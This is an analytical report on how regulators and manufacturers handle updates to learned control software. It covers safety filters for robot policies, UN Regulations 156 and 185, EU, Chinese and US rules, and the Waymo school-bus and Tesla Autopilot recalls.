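A filter without a dependable fallback gives much weaker protection. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a filter that guards the gripper, wrist and forearm. In simulation, it cut the share of attempts with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. On a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. When this filter can't find a safe action, it carries out the policy's own action, whereas a Simplex design would switch to the backup. Agarwal therefore presents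 the reduction as an experimental result and doesn't claim a guarantee. Because the collision rate depends on what the policy proposes, the manufacturer would have to measure it again for every new version of the policy.

Even if the safety layer is dependable, the manufacturer should test each new policy with the layer switched on, because two policies that perform equally well without it could differ greatly in how well they recover when it intervenes.

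### Hazards that depend on what the robot is holding

A layer that limits speed, force and space doesn't protect against every hazard. A speed that is harmless for a padded gripper may be dangerous if the gripper holds a knife. Römer and colleagues limited the energy of a possible impact to 0.265 joules for a person's hand that was free to move, 0.014 for a hand that the gripper could trap, and 0.001 for a fork near someone's eye. If the moving parts weigh 5 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 33, 7 and 2 centimetres per second. A layer that has no information about what the gripper holds must either apply the strictest limit all the time or sometimes allow too much energy.

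Dropping a load above someone is another example. Opening the gripper breaks no limit on the arm's speed or force, but a 2-kilogram box that falls 1.5 metres lands with about 29 joules of energy. Engineers can address this with a rule about position, where the safety layer keeps the gripper closed unless the gripper is above a crate or a shelf.

Some hazards depend on both the load and its position. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated a robot that carries metal objects over charged batteries. An object can cause a short circuit only if it comes close to both terminals at once. Their safety filter therefore needs an estimate of the object's size, and it worked less well when the estimate was wrong.

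This makes update A, the retrained object recognition, riskier than it looks. If the new packaging contains kitchen knives, a robot that used to leave them on the shelf will start carrying them past people. The layer works as before, but staying within its limits no longer keeps everyone safe. The manufacturer should therefore include a list of permitted goods in the safety argument and enforce it outside the policy, for instance in the software that assigns orders to the robot.

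A more flexible safety filter might accept rules in ordinary language, such as "keep blades away from people." *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates such filters because changing what counts as unsafe usually requires redesigning or retraining the filter. A language-conditioned filter could cover more hazards, but it would itself be a learned model that somebody has to validate.

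### Learned perception inside the safety function

Many filters already depend on learned models. Huang and colleagues used a neural network to find the obstacle in the camera picture, and Agarwal used one model to name the hazard and another to locate it. If the network misplaces or misses the obstacle, the filter keeps the arm away from the wrong place or does not restrict it at all. The mathematical guarantee covers only the obstacles the network detects.

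Someone assessing an update most needs to know whether the policy and the safety function share any weights. If one network recognises both goods and people, update A changes the safety function, so its old test results no longer apply. The manufacturer can avoid this by using a separate, frozen network to detect people, but may still need a notified body under the Machinery Regulation.

It can also use the learned detector only as an extra. Ding and colleagues fitted a robot with a laser-based obstacle stop but left it out of their safety argument because they had not established its reliability or independence. In the warehouse, a learned detector could slow the arm early when someone approaches, while a conventional scanner with a known performance level makes the final stop. If an update made the detector worse, the robot would brake later and more sharply but still stop in time.

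### Robots that fall when they lose power

Most industrial robots become safe when a switch cuts their power and the brakes engage, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the switch was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues studied this problem with a Unitree G1 humanoid in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety controller sent the stop command by radio. They could assess everything up to that command with established methods, but they had no failure rate for the software that then had to halt the robot while keeping it balanced, or for the ordinary computer that ran the software.

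In a robot that must balance, the balancing policy carries out the stop, so updating that policy changes the safety function. A manufacturer can still keep the balancing policy separate from the policy that handles goods and update only the goods-handling policy. This is harder if a single network controls the whole body, as in Figure's humanoid. Another solution is to keep people farther away than the robot could fall, but this gives up much of the reason for building a robot that can work where people do.

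A standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft, according to ISO. It covers legged or wheeled industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO's summary of the standard's scope does not mention software updates. A second part is meant to cover fitting these robots into workplaces.

### Stops that tempt people to disable the layer

People at a site can also defeat a safety layer that works perfectly. If a robot stops every time someone walks past, a supervisor under pressure may shrink the detection zone or cover the scanner. DGUV warns that unwanted stops create an "incentive for manipulation". Its researchers found that cautious workers kept extra distance from the zone, while others took the quickest route and accepted some stops as long as their output didn't suffer much. Floor markings combined with a warning area helped keep people out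 of the zone.

A warning area also lets the robot slow down before it has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which the permitted speed falls steadily as a person moves from an outer boundary to an inner one. If these boundaries were 2.57 and 1.57 metres from the warehouse robot, a person at 2.07 metres would halve its permitted speed.

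The layer's response to a dangerous action matters too. In the battery simulations, Cao and colleagues compared a filter that held the arm still with one that moved it away from the terminals. Holding the arm still lowered the success rate by 28 to 30 percentage points and didn't make short circuits any less likely.

A policy update can increase the number of stops without changing the safety layer. If a new version reaches into the aisle more often, the scanner will correctly stop the robot more often. The manufacturer should therefore compare the stops per shift under the old and new versions at a busy site, and hold back a new version that causes many more.

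## Updating vehicles under type approval

Suppose a carmaker sells a car that drives itself on main roads in several European countries. Its engineers find that the driving network brakes late for cyclists who ride out from behind parked vans, so they retrain it on recordings of such cyclists until it brakes earlier. Before the new version reaches a customer, the company must comply with UN Regulation 156, which covers how it manages updates of every kind, and with other regulations that cover the driving system itself. Regulation 156 relies mainly on certifying the company's procedures, and the UN's newest rules for driving systems take a similar approach. The company therefore makes the first judgement about how much the driving system has changed.

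### Managing the update under UN Regulation 156

A manufacturer that wants to update the software in cars it has sold needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the procedures, records and staff it uses to prepare and release updates. The certificate lasts for up to three years. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, audits the system and interviews the people involved, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. In the EU, the requirement has covered new vehicle types since July 2024. Since 7 July 2026 it has also covered every new complete vehicle whose manufacturer releases updates that affect approved characteristics.

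For the cyclist update, the company has to go through these steps:

1. It identifies the cars that should receive the update.
2. It checks that the new version works with the hardware and software in each of them. If cars from 2024 have a different front camera, the company needs results with that camera too.
3. It determines whether the update affects a type-approved system, adds a function that the approved car lacked, or affects anything else the car needs for safe driving.
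4. If the update affects an approval, the company asks the authority for an extension, and the authority may want new tests.
5. It records the cars, the software versions before and after, and the reasons for its decision in step 3.

The result of step 3 determines whether anyone outside the company looks at the update. Tesla's lower speed margin was an easy case because anyone can compare the new margin with the approved one. The cyclist update is harder to judge. It changes when the car brakes, and any approval tests with cyclists used the old network, but the company might still conclude that the approval is unaffected because the car's sensors, top speed and permitted roads stay the same.

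The manufacturer tracks approved software with an identification number called an RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a regulation, so a driver-assistance system approved under UN Regulation 171 has an R171SWIN. The manufacturer chooses this number, which represents the software that contributes to the approved characteristics, according to the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The number has to change when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. If the manufacturer decides in step 3 that the update needs neither, the number can stay the same even if every weight in the network has changed. An inspector who finds the same number in two cars can tell that their software belongs to the same approval, but not whether they run the same network.

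Regulation 156 sets extra requirements for over-the-air updates. The car must have enough power to finish the installation, and if the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The company must protect the file from tampering and tell the user what the update changes. If installing the update while driving would be dangerous, the car must stay parked until the installation ends. An update that requires a skilled task, such as recalibrating a sensor, can go ahead only when someone with that skill is present. These requirements help the cyclist update arrive and install intact, but an update containing a badly trained network can meet all of them.

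Governments discussed two sets of changes to these rules in 2026. One revises the voluntary guidance on Regulation 156, including how a company should assess an update's effect on compliance (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* describes the other, which would add matching provisions on software numbers and updates to the separate regulations for braking, steering, emergency braking, lane keeping and driver assistance. Consistent provisions matter for learned driving because one network can affect all of these systems, so a single retraining may raise the same question under five or six approvals. In September the UN working party on automated vehicles deferred the revised text to its next session.

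### What UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 add

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are switched on. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals, such as Japan and the EU's members. Global Technical Regulation 26 sets much the same requirements for a group that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

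UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185 can't apply before the end of January 2027 because a notice that the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July gives governments six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

Both sets of rules require a safety management system, which is the company's organisation for keeping the driving system safe from design to retirement. Auditors check it much as they check the update management system. The company must also write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The evidence comes from tests in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads, and the company must show that these tests are credible.

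Suppose a company claims in its safety case for version 1 of a driving network that the car gives way to cyclists who appear from behind an obstacle. The evidence is 500 simulated encounters, 40 on a test track and six months of driving on public roads. After retraining, all of these results come from a network that the company no longer installs. It can rerun the simulations overnight and the track tests in a week, but it can't repeat six months of driving before every release. The safety case for version 2 will therefore depend more on simulation, so flaws in the simulator will matter more. For example, if every simulated cyclist appears in good light, a network that misses cyclists in the shade may still pass.

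Manufacturers still largely decide how much testing is enough. In March, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained that the draft global regulation covered even the qualifications of individual simulation staff but gave no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The draft guidance doesn't give one either. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose for testing how the car responds when it can't continue driving. It also drops earlier references to statistical methods for choosing a sample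 size.

The rules for updates are also unfinished. In May 2026, a month before the adoption, the drafting group listed "system updates and thresholds" as future work. Such a threshold might determine, for instance, whether the company can add the cyclist results to its existing file or must resubmit the whole safety case. The Alliance said the draft was also unclear about what happens when a manufacturer changes a certified system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work.

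Answers may take years, as the group has asked for a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). In the meantime, assessors also have to deal with gaps in the text. In October 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs).

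### How the rules for particular driving systems treat a new version

The rules a driving system must meet depend on where it operates and on whether a person remains responsible for the driving. At level 3 on the usual scale of automation, a person has to take over when the car signals, while a level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without help.

| Rules | What they cover | When they apply |
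|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance, with the driver always responsible | Since September 2024 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in a set area, on a set route or in a car park | Since 2022, with further rules on parking since March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems generally | From the end of January 2027 at the earliest |
| Chinese standard GB 44721 | Automated driving at levels 3 and 4 | New types from July 2027, all types from July 2028 |

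The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle doing comparable work. Suppose human drivers on a shuttle's route have 10 injury crashes per 10 million kilometres, version 1 of the shuttle's network has 4, and version 2 has 6. Version 2 has 50% more injury crashes per kilometre than version 1, but its risk is not unreasonable under this definition. A manufacturer that wants to prevent such increases has to set its own limit on how much worse an update can be than the version it replaces, like the non-inferiority margin in an FDA plan.

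The global rules use a "competent and careful human driver" as their benchmark, which has the same weakness and is also hard to measure. The Alliance and Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, disagree about much else in the draft, but both objected that it doesn't specify how to show that a system is as good as such a driver.

It is also unclear when a retrained system becomes a new type. The EU regulation and UN Regulation 171 both define a vehicle type partly by the driving system's "characteristics and design", and neither definition mentions training or weights. If the weights are part of the design, every retraining could create a new type, but if only the sensors and the network's structure count, a company could retrain indefinitely within one type, even if the car ended up driving quite differently. Neither result is sensible, so in practice the authority has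 to look at how the car behaves.

The EU's rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, come closest to a standard test for each new version. They are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the 2022 regulation. The car may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. Testers place the smallest road user the system can detect, or a substitute object, in up to eight positions, including the middle of a parking space and behind a curve on a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can demand further scenarios.

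A manufacturer could repeat these tests after each retraining and compare the results directly. However, the manufacturer also specifies the size of the smallest object. If a new version no longer detected small children, the manufacturer could specify a larger object and still pass. An authority comparing two versions should therefore insist on the original object.

Until the March amendment, EU rules allowed no more than 1,500 registrations a year of each type of fully automated vehicle, which limited how many cars a faulty update could reach. The Commission now considers it appropriate to lift this limit, starting with valet parking. The operating manual for a parking system must also include a process for assessing planned changes to the place where it works. If the owner of a car park moves a ramp, the old test results may no longer apply, even if the software is unchanged.

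Driver assistance under Regulation 171 is easier to approve in one respect, because the rules rely on the driver to correct mistakes. But an update that improves the system can weaken this protection, because drivers supervise a system less as they come to trust it more, according to the regulation's introduction. Suppose the old version brakes late for cyclists 100 times and drivers correct all but 5 of these mistakes. If the new version braked late only 10 times but drivers, now less watchful, failed to correct 5 of them, cyclists would be no safer. A manufacturer therefore has to test the new version with drivers as well as on its own.

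Authorities also check some of Regulation 171's requirements by examining the system's design, such as its control strategies, because performance tests alone can't easily verify those requirements. This works well for a program whose braking rules an assessor can read. A single trained network may have no separate braking strategy to examine, in which case the assessor has to rely on tests.

China's GB 44721, a mandatory standard published on 30 July 2026, lists more of the required behaviour. For instance, if the person in a level 3 car doesn't take over, the car must be capable of changing lanes to stop at the roadside. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it should stop in its own lane with its hazard lights on, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A tester can check every new version for this behaviour. China's delegate told the UN working party in January that China had based its rules on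 the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions.

Under rules introduced in 2022, China also requires manufacturers to file each over-the-air update with the industry ministry before releasing it. They must provide supporting evidence for an update that changes a car's safety performance, and they need the ministry's approval for an update to automated driving at level 3 or above. The cyclist update would need that approval even if its manufacturer considered the change trivial, because the requirement depends on which function the update changes. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer would first decide whether the update affected an approved characteristic.

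### Whether retraining an end-to-end system can be a small change

Many driving systems have separate parts for recognising objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. An end-to-end system uses one AI model for all of this. In a paper for the October 2026 session of the UN drafting group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan says such systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to introduce in new places because they depend less on detailed maps. Japan also lists concerns, including that engineers have little insight into how the system reaches a decision and may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

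In a system with separate parts, the engineers might trace the late braking to object recognition and retrain only that part. The planning software stays the same, so some of its old test results remain useful, though it now receives different inputs. In an end-to-end system, the retraining can change the weights behind every manoeuvre. A UN working document on AI states that regulated safety systems don't learn on the road. It also states that retraining produces a new version, which engineers must validate, verify and assess again before releasing it under Regulation 156 (GlobalAutoRegs). On this view, a car could not have the equivalent of the warehouse robot's update C, in which each machine learns for itself.

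A retrained network can behave almost exactly like the old one, but the company can find this out only by testing far more than the behaviour it meant to fix. It could feed both networks the same recordings of 100,000 kilometres of driving and compare their steering and braking at each moment. If they differed noticeably in 0.1% of the moments, nearly all near cyclists, the change would look small. But the recordings might contain no child on a scooter or overturned lorry, so the comparison would not show that the change is small everywhere.

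Japan asked governments and industry in 2026 whether end-to-end systems need rules of their own. The common view was that they should not be a special case and that Regulation 185 generally covers them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Respondents also agreed that it is important to explain how these systems behave and to find the causes of failures.

Regulators have good reasons to avoid special rules for cars controlled by a single network. They can set the same requirements for a car's behaviour whether one network or five programs control it, because a cyclist is equally at risk either way. Single-network systems would also be hard to define as a category. Most systems with separate parts already use trained networks to recognise objects, and a manufacturer could escape the rule by splitting its network in two. A safety case also suits different designs, because each manufacturer has to make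 an argument that fits its own system.

This view is weakest when a manufacturer has to find the cause of a failure. SAE, an engineering standards organisation, proposed guidance for collisions during approval testing. If the driving system contributed to a collision, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and show how it had dealt with it before the system could be approved (GlobalAutoRegs). If the system is built from separate parts, engineers might find from the logs that it recognised a cyclist but predicted the wrong path. With an end-to-end system, the manufacturer may only be able to show that the failure stopped after retraining. That is weaker evidence, because the unidentified cause could produce a similar failure elsewhere, such as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus.

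Japan proposes to start with this problem by studying explainability as a basis for finding causes and correcting them, and then to discuss whether to amend Regulation 185 or only its guidance. End-to-end systems are on the agenda for the drafting group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Explanation requirements could apply to every driving system regardless of design, so they would be compatible with the majority view.

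### Certifying the process or examining each update

The Netherlands, which conducted a long review of Tesla's system, has proposed relying more on the manufacturer's process. In an October 2026 presentation, it suggested an audited AI management system covering training data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring. One stated advantage is that manufacturers would not need new approval for model updates (GlobalAutoRegs).

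The main argument for this approach is speed. Tesla releases a new version about every 12 days, so an authority that took 60 days to examine each one would have five under review at a time, and Tesla would have replaced each several times before its review ended. Cars that brake late for cyclists would keep doing so while the fix was under review. The company also knows its system better than any authority does, and auditors can examine one process in depth instead of hurrying through dozens of updates.

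Authorities could save some time and still do their own examination by approving a driving system separately from the car, as the United Kingdom has suggested. A supplier whose system is in ten models would then not need ten assessments. The UK paper also lists difficulties, including suppliers that withhold information and doubt about who is legally responsible.

The main argument against certifying the process is that the company judges its own changes. Suppose the retrained network brakes earlier for cyclists but notices motorcycles later, and the company's test set contains few motorcycles. The tests show no loss, so the company records that the update affects no approval and releases it. An auditor who later checks the file will find every step complete. Nobody outside the company looked for the problem because the company used those same tests to decide that the update affected no approval.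 An authority examining the update might also have missed the problem, but it would at least have chosen its own tests.

Critics on opposite sides share part of this objection. The Alliance argues that regulating a company's processes sets no minimum level of safety and relies on subjective judgement, even with outside reviewers. Its members prefer measurable performance standards, with manufacturers certifying their own compliance. Consumer Reports fears that, without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It wants the regulator or independent experts to check the manufacturer's claims.

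Certifying the process is therefore reasonable for most updates only if the manufacturer also shares some evidence about each new version with outsiders. It could run every version through the same set of driving scenarios, as the parking rules already make possible, and send the results to the authority on the day of release. If the cyclist update performed worse in the motorcycle scenarios, the authority, which has no stake in the release schedule, could then see the drop and ask for a full examination. A manufacturer might train its network to pass scenarios it knows in advance, so the authority should keep some of them secret and change those regularly.

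## Updating vehicles under self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection. The company whose cars brake late for cyclists could therefore install its retrained network in every car tonight. No federal regulation yet deals specifically with automated driving systems, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley.

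The manufacturer's main duty comes after it certifies a vehicle. If it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, it must report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tell the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. This is called a recall even when the repair is an over-the-air update. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative, demand documents and order a recall.

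When the defect is in the driving software, the repair is usually new driving software. The manufacturer has to describe this remedy to NHTSA but doesn't need the agency's permission to install it. A recall remedy can therefore be a policy update that the manufacturer releases on its own evidence and that, like any other update, can introduce a new fault. If NHTSA later doubts that a remedy worked, it can investigate the repair by opening a recall query, as it has done for Waymo and Tesla.

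### Waymo's cars and school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and drivers must generally wait until the arm is back in. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

The fault came from a software release dated 20 August 2025, in which Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software already had a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and drove the car off to clear the way. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer reports a recall. The feature for priority vehicles had not caused this problem before, so a test of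 the new predictions alone could easily have missed it.

By the time NHTSA received the recall report, Waymo had already finished the repair.

| Date | Waymo | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Installs the August release in most of its cars | |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on (first known case) | |
| 17 October | | Opens an investigation after a media report |
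| 30 October | Decides to send out a repair ahead of its normal release schedule | |
| 5–17 November | Installs the repair in all affected cars | |
| 24 November | | Asks whether a repair exists and whether Waymo will file a recall |
| 2 December | Decides to conduct a recall | |
| 3 December | | Asks for test results and a list of design changes |
| 10 December | Files the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles | |

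A media report described a Waymo car in Atlanta that drove around a stopped school bus, close to children who were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA wrote that similar incidents had very likely already happened, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Every affected car had already been running a software fix for a week when Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had one.

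In the repaired version, getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over waiting for a school bus. Waymo also made "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which its report does not describe. As evidence, the report cites only "successful validation", without giving the number of tests or a pass mark. A spokesperson told a local newspaper that the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

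NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for every relevant test with its results, every related design change since March 2020, and any such change that Waymo might install in the next 120 days. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a number needed to calculate how often the cars fail, before or after the repair.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had less confidence in the update. In a letter that November, it counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November to reassure it about the software. Waymo did not finish installing the repair until 17 November, so some of those five passes may have involved cars running the old version. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, which would have protected them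 whether or not the new software worked, but Waymo refused.

Waymo also tested two cars for four hours around seven buses of different makes, but two or three more violations followed, according to *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* in School Transportation News. Four hours of testing in a car park can show that a car recognises a stop arm, but it's a poor way to find faults that depend on traffic, such as the software wrongly determining that the car is in the way.

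A later incident had a different cause, an error by a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Retraining the driving network would not have corrected the assistant's error, so the manufacturer has to test the car and its remote staff together. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, which suggests that "better than human drivers" may be a low standard on that street.

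On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus violations it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency is examining whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

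The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. About nine weeks passed between mid-September 2025 and 17 November, and about 50 weeks between 17 November and the opening of the query. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 12 buses in the first period and 20 in the second. Most of the incidents would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.3 to 0.4. The actual rate may have fallen further or not at all, and any comparison would need to adjust for school holidays and for changes in how far the cars drove. The later incidents do show that either the repair did not end the problem it was meant to solve or the cars had more than one problem with school buses.

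### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot is Tesla's older driver-assistance system, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front while the driver supervises. NHTSA examined 956 reported crashes and found 467 relevant to its investigation. In 211 of them, the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 the car left a slippery road. At least 13 of the 467 crashes were fatal. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive.

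Tesla filed a recall for 2,031,220 vehicles on 12 December 2023. It accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out an update with five changes:

- an optional setting in which nudging the steering wheel turns off the cruise control as well as the steering, so that the car slows noticeably and the driver realises that Autopilot is off;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs away from highways;
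- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot comes on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two models.

All five changes concern the driver's supervision. Whether they work depends on how drivers respond, which Tesla could have measured by watching people use the old and new versions. NHTSA did not know whether Tesla had done this. In May 2024, five months after the recall, the agency asked Tesla how it had tested the changes on people and whether it had calculated how many crashes they would prevent (*Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024). An approval authority could have asked those questions before any car received the update.

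By then NHTSA had opened a recall query, on 25 April 2024, because updated Teslas had already had 20 crashes of the kinds it had investigated. In nine the car hit something in front of it, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver accidentally disengaged the automated steering. When the agency's test centre covered the driver-monitoring camera, it found no difference between the old and new versions in when warnings began. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Philip Koopman, an automated driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried to get away with the smallest possible remedy (Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*).

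The 20 crashes, like Waymo's violations, are a count without mileage, so they don't give a rate. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot each week, separately for cars with and without the update. The group without the update soon becomes too small to be useful. By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The owners who still haven't installed it probably drive differently from the rest, so they make a poor comparison.

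Tesla had also sent out updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in turning lanes, and NHTSA asked why the recall didn't include them. A manufacturer must report a safety defect, but it can describe a software change as an ordinary improvement, in which case the agency may learn little about it. This happened when NHTSA investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare and other poor visibility. Tesla had improved the software's ability to detect when its cameras couldn't see well, but NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had installed the change or in which cars. By Tesla's analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents under investigation. In March 2026 the agency moved the investigation to the stage that usually precedes a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, as reported in heise's *Tesla's remote control function*.

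NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on the Autopilot remedy by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query. Tesla has meanwhile changed part of the remedy, adjusting how sensitively the car monitors drivers who have just switched Autopilot on, so a favourable conclusion about the December 2023 version might not apply to the software the cars run now.

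### California's permits

States license drivers and make traffic law, and some also decide whether a car may operate without a driver. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to deploy them to the public. The company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

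The deployment permit is tied to the operational design domain the company has declared, and the company needs the DMV's approval before extending that domain, for instance to a new city. The permit isn't tied to one set of weights, so if Waymo retrained its network and kept the cars on the same streets at the same speeds, it generally wouldn't need to wait for the state to examine the new version. The August 2025 release changed how the cars predicted traffic but not where they drove, so it probably wouldn't have needed new approval under a system of this kind.

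California's strongest power is to take cars off the road before they are repaired. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise issued a recall and updated its software afterwards. But a regulator may hesitate to suspend a whole fleet over one fault. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would allow narrower measures, such as limits on the number of cars, their speed or where they operate. The proposal would also allow heavy driverless lorries and require more detailed reports of system failures. Since July 2026, a separate state law has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices could give the DMV an early sign that an update has gone wrong, provided that an officer sees the violation.

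### Federal plans in 2026

The federal government is mostly trying to make driverless cars easier to deploy. The Department of Transportation's framework for automated vehicles, announced in April 2025, aims to promote safety, remove regulatory barriers and speed up commercial use. Its main projects include adapting safety standards that assume a human driver and making it easier to get exemptions from those standards. None of these measures requires NHTSA to examine an update before release.

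NHTSA led the American delegation in the UN talks that produced Global Technical Regulation 26, which uses safety cases and audits of manufacturers. The regulation does not automatically become American law, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. Competent reviewers may disagree about whether a safety case succeeds, whereas laboratories that test whether a car stops within a certain distance should get the same answer.

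NHTSA is using voluntary guidance instead. In an October 2026 presentation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the agency listed possible chapters on safety cases, testing, remote assistance, continuous safety monitoring and "post-deployment enhancement", a term that seems to include policy updates. It opened a public consultation on the topics on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep it open for a year. The chapters could describe good evidence for an update, but a manufacturer that ignored them would break no rule.

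The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated driving, replace many of the states' differing rules, and require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. How such a law would affect updates depends on whether manufacturers must revise the safety case before each release and whether anyone outside the company has to read it. If Congress overrode state permit requirements without settling those points, a faulty update could face less outside control than it does in California today.

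### Whether acting afterwards is enough

Speed is the best argument for the American system, as it is for certifying a manufacturer's process. Waymo had repaired every affected car 18 days after deciding to release the fix. A company can sometimes act faster. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded road that it could not cross, and that same day the company changed how its fleet operated, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

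Real traffic also produces evidence that no test programme does. Waymo's validation before the August release evidently missed the fault with school buses, which the fleet encountered within weeks, and there's no strong reason to think an authority's tests would have found it. Some faults also don't justify a long review. NHTSA received reports of about 100 crashes involving a Tesla feature that moves a parked car by smartphone, but all the reported damage was to property. Tesla improved the software, and the agency closed its investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

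Regulators who act after an update is released rely on evidence from road users who haven't agreed to take part in a test. In one of the Austin incidents, a Waymo car drove past a school bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, and Tesla filed its recall 28 months later, by which time the agency's file included fatal crashes. Acting afterwards works best for faults that show up often and do little harm each time. If an update caused one extra death per 500 million miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would take almost five years, on average, to have the first such death. By then the company would have replaced the software many times, and nobody could easily connect the death to the update.

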